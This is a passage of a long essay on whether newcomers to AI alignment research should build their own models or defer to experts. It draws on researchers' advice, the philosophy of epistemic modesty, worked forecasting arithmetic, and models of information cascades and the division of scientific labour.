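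It is better only if results grow faster than effort. Suppose that work on the nine wrong agendas is worth nothing, and that a whole career spent on the right one produces 1 unit of value. A newcomer who commits to one agenda at random has a 10 per cent chance of producing that unit, so the expected value is 0.1. A newcomer who divides the career equally is certain to spend a tenth of it on the right agenda. What that tenth is worth depends on how results grow:

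| Results grow with | Commit to one at random | A tenth on each |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (linear returns) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The square of effort (increasing returns) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| The square root of effort (diminishing returns) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | √0.1 ≈ 0.32 |

If returns are linear, the two strategies do equally well, but spreading the effort is safer because it always produces something. If returns are squared, commitment is ten times better. If returns diminish, spreading is much better.

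Increasing returns seem the most realistic for one person near the start of a career. Nanda compares forming an inside view to doing a PhD, which takes years to give someone an expert's understanding of one small area. A student who split a four-year PhD evenly among ten topics would have less than five months for each and would probably finish no thesis. Returns are more likely to diminish once many people work on an agenda, so a field has reasons to spread its effort that an individual doesn't have.

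A newcomer doesn't have to choose an agenda blindly. Suppose they spend a tenth of their effort exploring, which produces nothing directly, and the rest on one agenda. If returns grow with the square of effort, the remaining nine-tenths can produce at most 81 per cent of what full effort would. Exploring still raises their expected return if it increases their chance of picking the right agenda from 10 per cent to more than about 12.3 per cent, since 0.123 × 0.81 is roughly 0.1. Nanda's three internships before joining Anthropic were exploration of this kind.

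The argument holds even if the newcomer didn't invent the model. They take it from someone else and still think it is 90 per cent likely to be wrong. Their all-things-considered view stays divided among ten researchers, while their daily decisions follow one researcher's model. Bob's case is compatible with this, because his mistake was to adopt Alice's conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Nanda thinks mentors are valuable mainly because they lend people their conceptual frameworks, which the learner slowly absorbs and then builds on. While working under Olah, he made it a top priority to absorb as many of Olah's frameworks as he could.

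### Where a model has to generalise

Another commenter on Nanda's advice suggested a way to decide which parts of a model a researcher can keep copying from others. The commenter argued that an inside view is useful because it generalises to questions nobody has answered yet. Copying respected people doesn't help with those questions, because they can only pass on conclusions they have already reached, but it works fine where a researcher doesn't need new thoughts. The commenter concluded that people overrate inside views when repeating other people's thinking, but not when doing their own.

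The advice that followed resembled Shah's suggestion to pick an area on trust and then build a view of it. Someone who wants to interpret AI agents that plan using an internal model of their environment should understand how such agents work, what methods exist for interpreting them, and roughly how that subfield has developed. They can take much of the general case about AI risk on trust and explore other parts as their interests lead them.

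A third commenter thought that people have new ideas when they know a combination of facts that nobody else does, so an idea that seems obvious to them looks weird or wrong to everyone else. If so, a researcher who tries to learn exactly what the leading figures know loses an advantage. The commenter quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who advised people who want new thoughts to get a problem reasonably clear and then refuse to look at any answers until they have worked out how they would approach it. Hamming still told them to keep up with the literature, but more to find problems than solutions. The commenter acknowledged that this advice came from more settled fields, where it is easier to find out that a new idea is wrong.

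*If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* argues that researchers need their own model more in alignment than in a mature field such as chemistry. A chemist can be productive without working out why chemistry matters, because chemists already know which questions are open and how to test them. Alignment researchers have poor feedback and no agreement on the basic questions, so a researcher who can't explain why alignment is hard can't tell whether a project matters. The post holds that deferral "has a ceiling", though it accepts that newcomers can get by for a while on the recommendations of careers advisers and funders.

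Parts of the field may have become more like chemistry since Shah wrote his comment. In December 2025, Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that his team knew what it needed to do but had trouble getting it done. Over the previous year or two, the team had come to need more people who would implement the obvious solution, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal one and write a cool paper about it. Research taste still mattered, for example in designing a good test of whether a safety measure works.

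These implementers also need a detailed model, but of Gemini, Google's AI system. Shah said Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change meant to make it safer can unexpectedly damage something else. An engineer who understands those interactions can contribute a lot while taking the case for the safety measure on trust.

In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen draws almost the opposite lesson from recent progress. AIs can now do much of the implementation of research, so Lermen's intuition is that someone who understands AI safety deeply but has no technical skill is worth more than a skilled person with no understanding of it. Shah's description of his team's hiring needs is better evidence about that team than a general intuition, but it is older. If AIs take over more of the implementation, more researchers will be in Alice's position. They will need their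 own model to explain what they want to a capable assistant that doesn't share it.

### Un-deferring on the hardest problems

In November 2025, Benson-Tilsen went further than Shah in advice for people who want to work on the central technical problem of designing an AGI that does what humans want. The advice doesn't cover governance, fundraising or anything else that isn't about minds and how to design them, and it isn't for people mainly looking for a job. Benson-Tilsen believes this problem is probably harder than anything humanity has done and that nobody is close to knowing how to solve it.

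Benson-Tilsen advises beginners to assume they already defer to others and to "un-defer" gradually by investigating for themselves. He considers their deference normal and necessary, but expects it to stop most of them from contributing much. The most important things to investigate are the background assumptions that determine what a person chooses to study. People often don't question these assumptions until years later, when they have already built a research career on them. Beginners should still study what others have learned, since the field also suffers because people don't build on each other's work.

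In a discussion below *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Benson-Tilsen wrote that people can't avoid deferring and can only choose which questions to "undefer" on, and in what order. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk and decision theory, thought this excused researchers too easily. Many of them had deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy, and Dai considered some of Yudkowsky's mistakes obvious at the time. Dai argued that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on strategic questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that becoming an expert on even one of them would take at least a career, and was certainly out of reach for a young person just starting to think about how to help. The two disagreed less than it seemed, because Benson-Tilsen had also told dozens of newcomers, roughly between 2016 and 2019, to stop trying so hard to defer and to try to become experts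 on key questions.

Benson-Tilsen warns against following the advice superficially. A newcomer who has heard that they should question assumptions may ask what alignment is, or what an AI should be aligned to. These questions are important and have no satisfactory answers, but people often ask them because the assumptions behind them are the easiest to challenge, and because asking them lets people avoid hearing what a more experienced person is trying to teach. Benson-Tilsen calls this the "'Outside the Box' Box". It is harder for newcomers to keep doubting the assumptions behind other people's conclusions while also learning from those people.

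A research mentor's post, *Common advice 3: asking why one more time*, suggests a way to tell which doubts are worth pursuing. The mentor's junior collaborators can nearly always explain why they got their main result, but often get stuck when asked why that explanation holds. The mentor therefore advises them to go one level deeper than they would by default. Someone who keeps asking why will never finish anything, so they should concentrate on questions whose answers, if surprising, would change the main conclusion. For Bob, "why would robustness make AI safer?" is such a question. The mentor was writing about experiments, though, and would have people stop before they reach the philosophy of science, whereas Benson-Tilsen wants newcomers to keep going and ask what truth, goodness and concepts are.

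Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important problems are hard to explain to outsiders, so people who work on them have more trouble finding funding, jobs, mentors and collaborators. Newcomers can decide not to accept these difficulties. Benson-Tilsen would much rather they said so than took a loosely related job and persuaded themselves that it addressed the hard part.

How far a newcomer should follow this advice depends largely on whether alignment needs new basic concepts. Benson-Tilsen thinks it does, and said in the comments that it barely makes sense to call most current work "alignment research", comparing it to people in ancient Greece trying to reach the moon by drawing nicer sketches of it. Shah told Wiblin that researchers can make progress by looking at what goes wrong in present systems, forecasting what will go wrong in the next few, and fixing it with fairly normal machine learning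 research. A newcomer who agrees with Shah can take many more background assumptions from others. Benson-Tilsen's advice draws on about a decade of working on the problem and on mentoring others, with, by Benson-Tilsen's own account, unknown success.

### Motivation

A researcher also has to keep working on the problem for years, and some people can't do that while relying on someone else's judgement. This is Nanda's main personal reason for wanting an inside view. He says he overthinks things, and that deferring feels like overriding his own beliefs, while a view he formed himself feels like a description of how the world is.

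*Dangers of deference* suggests two reasons why borrowed beliefs might be discouraging. Someone who acts on a borrowed opinion can't fully see why the action is good, so part of them isn't convinced. They also have less reason to learn. If Bob will do whatever Alice recommends, a new paper on robustness can't change what he does, and he may stop reading such papers. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), Benson-Tilsen again lists the loss of intrinsic motivation among the costs of deference, along with its effects on groups.

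These observations describe a few people, and others differ. Researchers who simply enjoy their work may not need a theory of how it prevents a catastrophe. Trying to form a view wears some people down. Nanda tells those who find it very hard and unmotivating that it probably isn't their comparative advantage, and that they are allowed to stop.

His own compromise is to try hard to think for himself but defer a lot on big decisions. Trying is enough to keep him motivated even when he suspects that his conclusions are wrong.

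## Whether a newcomer's own view is likely to be more accurate

Nanda has a general reason to suspect that his own conclusions are wrong. He predicts that two simple ways of deferring to others would be more accurate than the vast majority of inside views, though he doesn't think either is great. A newcomer could list the five alignment researchers they consider smartest and most respected, and believe whatever most of them believe on each question. Or they could pick one of the five at random and believe everything that person believes.

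Nanda points out that many people in the field have inside views they find compelling, and that these views contradict each other, so feeling convinced is poor evidence of being right. He hasn't tested the prediction, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it for the biggest questions. The prediction fits two older arguments for deferring, neither of which is about AI.

### The case for deferring

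Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, imagines two instruments that test whether an object has some property, one right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Anyone who can use only one should use the more accurate one, even if the other is their own eyes. Huemer thinks the same applies to public controversies. An ordinary person who wants true beliefs should adopt the experts' consensus, because the experts are intelligent and well informed and have spent a long time on the question. If the experts have no consensus, the person should suspend judgement, since he or she probably won't settle a question that the experts couldn't.

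Huemer argues against using both instruments because an amateur's reading adds very little and people are tempted to give their own impressions too much weight. The arithmetic mostly supports the first point. Suppose the instruments are right 80 and 60 per cent of the time and make independent errors, and the two possible answers start out equally likely. When the readings agree, they are right about 86 per cent of the time (0.48/0.56). When they disagree, the better instrument is still right about 73 per cent of the time (0.32/0.44). So the weaker reading should affect the user's confidence but never which answer they accept.

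Huemer also describes a sincere undergraduate who has passed a course in critical thinking, thoroughly studied a dispute in ethics and reached a conclusion. Few professors would adopt the conclusion on that evidence, so it seems odd for them to tell the student to rely on it. Similarly, one could ask why a newcomer who has just finished a course on AI risk should rely on their own conclusion if nobody else should change their mind on hearing it.

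*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for an even stronger position. In Lewis's example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all their evidence about a particular tree. Adam is 80 per cent sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. A bystander who knows nothing about trees, but knows the two are equally reliable, should say 60 per cent. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60 per cent too, because each knows everything the bystander knows. Adam's 80 per cent already reflects his reasons for thinking the tree is an oak, so he would be counting those reasons twice if he gave them extra weight.

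When one person is much better informed than another, Lewis would adopt the better-informed view rather than average the two, since someone who can read an atomic clock learns essentially nothing more from a sundial. In general, Lewis thinks people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally good judge. Months of careful study make little difference to this. If professional economists disagree about macroeconomics, a bystander wouldn't change their mind because one more amateur agreed with one side, and the amateur shouldn't give their own conclusion more weight than the bystander does.

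Experts do disagree about AI risk, so both arguments imply that a newcomer should not be confident of any answer. This is also a problem for Nanda's second method, because someone who adopts all of one randomly chosen researcher's beliefs will be far too sure of them. They can still work from that researcher's model, as long as they remember that it may well be wrong.

### Replies to the case for deferring

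Some philosophers have answered Huemer by asking what trust involves, or why thinking for oneself is valuable. Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, argues that reasonable trust in authorities already requires critical thinking, since someone has to work out, for instance, who the authorities are and whether they agree. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, and instead connects its value to forming a critical identity and acting on it. Jonathan Matheson, in *Why Think for Yourself?*, accepts that someone else is nearly always better placed to answer a question, but defends thinking for oneself as a way to gain understanding, which takes more than being told the answer. Vaidya and Matheson could both be right even if thinking for themselves doesn't make newcomers' beliefs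 more accurate.

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) challenges the argument about accuracy. He thinks how far to trust experts depends on the incentives and feedback they work under. The short-term pricing of large companies' shares is at one extreme, because traders soon learn whether they were right, anyone who spots an error can get rich by correcting it, and nobody can veto the correction. An amateur who thinks they have found a mispriced share should doubt their own reasoning first.

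His contrasting example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else could set the policy, so a mistake could last for years. An outsider who followed the arguments could reasonably conclude that the bank was wrong. Soon afterwards, under new leadership, the bank began creating far more money. Yudkowsky reports that the economy, which had been shrinking in real terms, then grew by 2.3 per cent.

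One policy change in one country is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the example cherry-picked. He was also partly deferring to others, since he got the criticism from economics bloggers whose predictions had seemed good to him, and Nobel laureates had said much the same. He mentions in the same chapter that he was badly wrong when he endorsed a contrarian theory of obesity.

The argument about incentives is more useful than the anecdote. Almost nobody worked on alignment before 2015, and Yudkowsky asks whether he should have inferred from academics' lack of interest at the time that there was nothing useful to do. If universities had little reason to reward such work, that lack of interest was weak evidence about its value.

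Lewis asks anyone who argues like this, "How are you better?" Showing that the experts are biased isn't enough, since amateurs may have the same biases and know less. Even a biased expert may be more accurate than an unbiased amateur. A drug company wants evidence that its product works, for example, but such evidence is easier to get when the product actually works. Lewis has also looked at people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, and thinks their bold claims are right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than not.

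Huemer accepts, as an exception, that people may do better by thinking for themselves if something makes the experts less able than ordinary people to assess the arguments, or if the experts haven't seriously tried. A newcomer would need evidence that one of these conditions holds, beyond the field's poor feedback. Alignment researchers can't run a trial to check a forecast of catastrophe, so they could stay wrong for a long time. That is a reason to trust them less, but it gives newcomers no reason to trust themselves more, since they can't run a trial either.

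### How much weight a novice's estimate deserves

Lewis thinks a much worse instrument adds essentially nothing, and Huemer thinks it adds a little. There is a standard formula for combining two estimates that shows when each of them is right. Suppose a novice and an expert both estimate the year in which AI will reach some milestone. The novice's typical error is σn and the expert's is σe. The correlation between their errors, ρ, measures how far they tend to miss in the same direction. If the combined estimate gives the novice a weight of w and the expert a weight of 1 − w, its expected squared error is

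w²σn² + (1 − w)²σe² + 2w(1 − w)ρσnσe

This is smallest when

w = (σe² − ρσnσe) / (σn² + σe² − 2ρσnσe)

Suppose the expert is typically off by 5 years and the novice by 10. The best weight then depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the novice | Typical error of the combined date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25/125 = 0.2 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 | 12.5/100 = 0.125 | 4.8 years |
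| 0.5 | 0/75 = 0 | 5 years, the same as the expert alone |

If a novice's errors are independent of a forecaster's, combining their estimates can reduce the typical error even when the novice is twice as noisy, though only by about half a year. Giving the novice too much weight can easily lose that gain. The student who moved from 2040 to 2034 when she heard that a forecaster said 2030 was giving her own date a weight of 0.4. Under these assumptions, her typical error after the move is 5 years, the same as if she had adopted 2030. The best combined date would have been 2032, and splitting the difference at 2035 would have been worse than copying the forecaster.

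The correlation depends on where the novice's view came from. Suppose she starts from the expert's date and adds some unrelated mistakes of her own while working through the argument. Her estimate then contains all of the expert's error, so ρσnσe equals σe² and her weight is zero, whatever the size of her own mistakes (the bottom row of the table). A view copied from the experts therefore doesn't improve on their estimate, even if the novice can explain it fluently.

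In this example, a correlation above 0.5 would make the novice's weight negative, so the best estimate would move away from her date. Using a negative weight in practice would be unwise because it depends on knowing the correlation precisely.

The formula assumes that neither person is biased, meaning that each person's errors would average out to zero over many estimates. It also assumes that the size of the errors and their correlation are known, but nobody has a long series of past forecasts about superhuman AI from which to measure them. The formula also suits dates better than yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

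It also treats the expert as one person. Lewis points out that when people make independent errors, the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the error of a typical guess. With five independent experts who are each typically off by 5 years, the best weight for the student's own estimate falls from 0.2 to just under 0.05. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, while hers remain independent, the weight is about 0.13. Experts who have all read the same essays provide less information than the same number of independent experts, and averaging can't remove a bias they all share.

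### Choosing which experts to trust

Lewis admits that modesty is harder to apply when it is unclear who the experts are. For example, most people believe in God, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion do. These specialists have spent the most time on the arguments, but believers are more likely to enter the field, so Lewis gives the specialists' agreement less weight.

The same kind of selection affects AI risk. Suppose 1,000 capable people hear the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Half of them give it a 1 per cent chance, 300 give it 5 per cent, 150 give it 20 per cent, and 50 give it 60 per cent. Only the last two groups think the risk is worth a career, so only they enter the field. A newcomer who later asks everyone in the field will get an average answer of 30 per cent, although the average among all 1,000 was 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, and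 8 per cent isn't necessarily the better estimate, because the 200 who entered the field have learned much more about the question. But the newcomer can't assume that everyone who understands the argument ends up near 30 per cent.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which is based on interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, warned of this bias. Everyone approached already accepted, at least to some extent, that AI was an existential risk. The sample also lacked people at the pessimistic end, because nobody was available from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Even in this group, seven people more or less accepted the usual story of a takeover by misaligned AI and two explicitly disagreed with it. *Big Picture AI Safety* concluded that the field was more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer.

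In a post about deference, Buck Shlegeris wrote that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that this fails wherever the movement is systematically wrong. If AI risk isn't a big deal, people who have spent longer in the movement will have worse opinions about it, and nobody will notice because they all agree. Ngo therefore distinguished an outside view that defers to the community's experts from a broader one that also counts experts elsewhere.

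Another commenter, Linch, wondered whether the movement should accept the risk of a shared mistake, as investors do when they fund many startups and expect some to fail. Ngo answered that startups are eventually "judged by reality", whereas a movement that is wrong about how to do good might never find out and could keep absorbing resources.

A third commenter, David Manheim, argued that people whose opinions are highly correlated should look for sources of disagreement, even ones that are slightly less reliable on average. Suppose the student has consulted one expert from the community, who is typically off by 5 years. By the formula, adding a second, equally accurate insider whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's reduces the typical error only to about 4.7 years. Adding instead an outsider who is typically off by 6.5 years, but whose errors are independent of the first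 expert's, reduces it to about 4.0 years.

The student still has to decide which outsiders are relevant. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s who asks whether explosives could become vastly more powerful. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Lewis suggests checking whether the groups have talked to each other and, if so, which one changed its mind. For AI risk, she could look at whether machine learning researchers or economists who were initially dismissive change their minds after studying the arguments in detail.

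Lewis concedes that this starts to look a lot like forming an inside view, since a person had to understand something about the bomb to know that the question was about physics. One compromise is for newcomers to work out for themselves which considerations matter, then defer to others on how much weight each deserves. The student can do this with her tree of claims by taking figures on chip production from people who study chips and figures on training from people who train models, without asking either group to judge the whole argument.

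### Whether to defer to a pioneer

The most heated argument about trusting a particular expert concerned Yudkowsky. In 2022 he had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, worried that people were giving this too much weight because of who had said it, and that newcomers were especially likely to do so. The post lists predictions that look wrong or overconfident in hindsight:

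- Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010, with human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that improved itself. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

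Garfinkel concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. A better method, though still far from ideal, would be to give a lot of weight to the average view of all such people. Garfinkel added that selection effects might make even that average too pessimistic.

Garfinkel described the post's examples as cherry-picked. He later conceded that its main claim was under-supported, because he hadn't properly weighed these predictions against the reasons to trust Yudkowsky, who had developed many of the original arguments and had probably thought about them longer than anyone. Garfinkel still held that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and they may have been early because they were overconfident. However,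 Yudkowsky's mistakes haven't all been in the same direction. In *Inadequate Equilibria* he says he lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster, on certain measures, than Yudkowsky expected.

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong conclusion. For people who break new ground, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People with cleaner records often have them because they never made big claims. Comparing records also favours people who publish their all-things-considered views over people who publish their independent impressions, though the second group may contribute more ideas. Ngo thought the main benefit of deferring on big-picture questions is learning which ideas to take seriously, and the exact probabilities matter much less.

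Shah called this an overly research-centric position. Probabilities matter a great deal to someone who has to decide now, such as a funder choosing between AI safety and protection against engineered pandemics. Suppose AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, which is roughly what Shah took Yudkowsky to believe. Then preventing extinction by pandemic matters only in the one case in 10,000 where AI wouldn't kill everyone anyway. If the chance is under 50 per cent, the pandemic work keeps more than half its value.

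Ngo replied that the funder shouldn't adopt that number without also adopting Yudkowsky's low opinion of what money can do about AI. A person's answers to different questions depend on each other, so Ngo would defer to whole worldviews, adjusted for overconfidence, rather than to separate estimates. Nanda's majority vote can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose three researchers agree that AI safety is urgent if and only if AGI is both near and dangerous. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is near but safe, and the third thinks it is dangerous but distant. Most of them think AGI is near, most think it is dangerous, and most think safety isn't urgent. Someone who adopts all three majority views ends up with a combination that none of the researchers holds and that contradicts the condition they all accept.

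Garfinkel pointed out that he and Ngo were partly answering different questions. One was whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, and the other was whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. A newcomer can say yes to the first and no to the second, and would then read Yudkowsky to find out what might go wrong but consult a wider group about how likely it is.

### How far apart the forecasts are

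The wider group disagrees even about how soon human-level AI will arrive. *Big Picture AI Safety* cites three sets of forecasts, with median dates of 2047 in a survey by AI Impacts (1,714 responses), 2031 on the forecasting site Metaculus (154 people), and 2032 on the prediction market Manifold (313 people).

The 17 experts interviewed also disagreed about what this AI would be like. Seven expected it to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Four thought progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this was unlikely.

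Some of the disagreement about dates may come from how the questions defined human-level AI. The interviewer defined it as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person, and many of the experts found this too simple. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, thought it plausible that the first AIs to automate most human labour would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others. Two people who expect the same systems could therefore give different dates for "human-level" AI.

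The forecasts also date from about 2024, and the same groups might answer differently now because AI has advanced a great deal since. None of the three medians is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

On Huemer's and Lewis's advice, a newcomer who finds that informed people disagree this much should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than pick a side. That range includes both the student's estimate of 2040 and the 2034 she reached by deferring to one forecaster.

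## What independent views do for the field as a whole

Deferring can make one person's beliefs more accurate and still leave the people around her worse informed. The student moved her date for human-level AI from 2040 to 2034 because a forecaster said 2030. A friend who now asks both of them hears 2030 and 2034 and thinks two people independently reached the early 2030s, when only one has. The friend would have learned something new from the student's original estimate of 2040, but the student no longer mentions it.

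A view that is probably wrong can still be useful to other people. Economists and philosophers of science have modeled when this happens and how much it matters.

### How a group copies its way into a mistake

When people can see what others did, copying them can be the best choice, whatever their own information suggests. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, use journal refereeing to explain how these information cascades start. If a referee learns that another journal has rejected a paper, they have some reason to lean towards rejection, because referees can't judge quality perfectly. If they reject it too, a referee at a third journal has even more reason to do so.

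In a simple version, people choose between two research agendas, A and B, which at the start are equally likely to be the better one. Each person studies the question privately and gets a signal that points to the better agenda two times in three. They announce their choices one at a time, without giving reasons. Everyone wants to be right, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own signal.

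The first person announces whatever their signal suggests. The second does too, because their signal either agrees with the first person's choice or leaves the evidence balanced. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. If both chose A, the third person should choose A even with a signal for B, since that is two signals against one. The fourth person knows the third would have chosen A either way, so they learn nothing from that choice and copy the first two as well, as does everyone after them.

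| First two signals | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone settles on the better agenda |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone settles on the worse agenda |
| One of each | 4/9 | The next two people start again |

Starting again doesn't change the odds, so the chance that the group ends up wrong is 1/9 divided by (1/9 + 4/9), or 20 per cent. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is less than 2 per cent. In the version Bikhchandani and colleagues analysed, people with balanced evidence toss a coin. Others then learn less from the second choice, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 2/7, about 29 per cent.

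If 101 people with the same quality of signal judge independently and then vote, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. In the queue, 101 identical choices may contain no more information than two people's signals, and an outsider who sees them should be only 80 per cent confident that the choice is right. A majority vote of five independent people would be almost as reliable.

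Nobody in the queue has reasoned badly, since a person far down it is right nearly 80 per cent of the time by copying and only 67 per cent of the time alone. But if the first 21 people write down their own signals before hearing anyone else's, and everybody later follows the majority, that majority is right about 94.4 per cent of the time. Most of the 21 could have been right more often by copying, but everyone after them gains.

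The 21 can publish their independent impressions while still believing and acting on the majority view, provided they say which is which. Giving reasons helps too. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their queue with one in which people can see all the earlier signals. A mistake can't last in that version, because each new signal joins the common pool even when the person who holds it chooses against it, and a long enough run of contrary signals changes what people choose. Researchers who announce that they have joined an agenda add nothing to that pool unless they also explain what they found when they looked into it.

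Cascades are also fragile, since so little information supports them. A small piece of public news can reverse the behaviour of a large group, which is how Bikhchandani and colleagues explain fads.

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. They used two urns, one with two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, the other with the reverse. They chose an urn at random and privately showed each of six participants one ball drawn from it, putting the ball back each time. A ball pointed to the correct urn two times in three, as in the example above. The participants took turns guessing which urn it was after hearing the earlier guesses, and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible.

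This shows that people sometimes set aside what they have seen for themselves, but not that they do it by calculating probabilities. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested whether people reason this way and found little evidence that they do. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' behaviour much better. People who follow that rule lose some accuracy but leave better evidence for those behind them, so real groups may be less prone to cascades than the model suggests. Alignment researchers also publish long arguments and express degrees of confidence, whereas people in the queue can only say A or B.

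### Why a field shouldn't all back its best idea

Even if everyone in a field shared their evidence perfectly, the field could still have a problem, because they might all reach the same reasonable conclusion and work on the same thing.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) gives a hypothetical example from eighteenth-century chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence gives a probability of 0.51 to the old theory that a substance called phlogiston explains burning, and 0.49 to Lavoisier's new chemistry. At noon an experiment reverses the numbers. If every chemist worked on the more probable theory, they would all work on phlogiston that morning and switch to Lavoisier's chemistry that afternoon. Anyone directing the whole community would want some chemists on each theory throughout.

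Kitcher also works through a choice of methods. Chemists want to find the structure of a molecule, and they all agree that X-ray crystallography is more promising than guessing and building models. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited effort, and let k measure how quickly results respond to extra workers. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will work, and that n workers give a method a chance of success of p(1 − e^(−kn)), so each extra worker adds less than the last. With N workers in total, the best number to put on the first method is

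n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3 and k is 0.05. If everyone uses crystallography, the chance of success is about 60 per cent. The best split, with 57 on crystallography and 43 on models, raises it to about 83 per cent. This holds even if everyone agrees that crystallography is twice as promising, because the sixtieth crystallographer adds very little, while the first model-builder opens up a separate chance of success.

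If results respond more slowly to effort (k = 0.005), the same 100 people should all use crystallography. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of workers before they achieve much. In that case, a small community may do better to concentrate on one method, and one person who leaves for a neglected method may accomplish almost nothing. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory director to switch methods along with a whole group. Similarly, a newcomer with an unusual research agenda may need to recruit others before the field benefits from the extra variety.

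This is an argument for dividing work among different approaches, which is not quite the same as having people believe in different approaches. A chemist can think crystallography is more promising and still build models because too few others are doing it. Kitcher thinks this makes sense only for someone who sees the search as a joint project, since someone who cared only about their own success would pick the more promising method. Newcomers who want to help the field could likewise choose a neglected agenda without persuading themselves that it is the best one. But as Shah's example of Bob showed, they still need to understand it well enough to do good work.

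Self-interest can help spread researchers across methods. Kitcher imagines chemists who want only a prize, which everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning. They leave a crowded method because too many people would compete for the prize. With the numbers above, they settle at 72 on crystallography and 28 on models, and the community has about an 81 per cent chance of success. But this depends on everyone knowing the probabilities, which Kitcher admits is an idealisation. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changed how this kind of model behaves. They conclude in the research summary *Division of Cognitive Labor* that such models can't show that competition to be first produces the best division of labour.

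Some philosophers go further and defend the Independence Thesis, which says that rules for good individual reasoning and rules for a good research community are logically independent. People who each follow the evidence may together neglect a good idea, and someone who clings to a theory unreasonably may keep it alive until new evidence arrives. Kitcher cites the few geologists who defended continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when there seemed to be rigorous proof that no force could move the continents. Most neglected theories are not vindicated in this way, so not every stubborn person helps the field.

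### Whether researchers can share too much

The philosopher Kevin Zollman concluded from computer simulations that a community may find the truth more often if its members see less of each other's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model and tests how far the result holds.

A group of doctors has an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor treats a batch of patients with the drug she currently thinks is better. She then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the doctors she is connected to. In one arrangement every doctor sees all the results, while in another the doctors form a ring and each sees only her own results and her two neighbours'.

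The new drug is better, but it may produce bad results early on by chance. If every doctor sees those results, they may all go back to the old drug, leaving nobody to test the new one and discover the mistake. In the ring, only a few doctors see the bad results at first, so somebody elsewhere is likely to continue with the new drug for long enough to show that it works. Fully connected groups agree sooner but are more often wrong.

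In Zollman's simulations, the new drug worked 50.1 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. Rosenstock and colleagues tested many other settings, running at least 10,000 simulations of each. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000 patients, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank as the group grew. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better drug every time and the fully connected group found it 99.12 per cent of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

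Reduced communication therefore helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, data comes in small batches, and the rival theories perform almost equally well. Alignment may well meet these conditions on its largest questions, where experiments provide little evidence about whether one agenda would prevent a catastrophe better than another. It is less likely to meet them when researchers compare two ways of detecting deception in a model and can run thousands of trials. Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities resemble which simulation.

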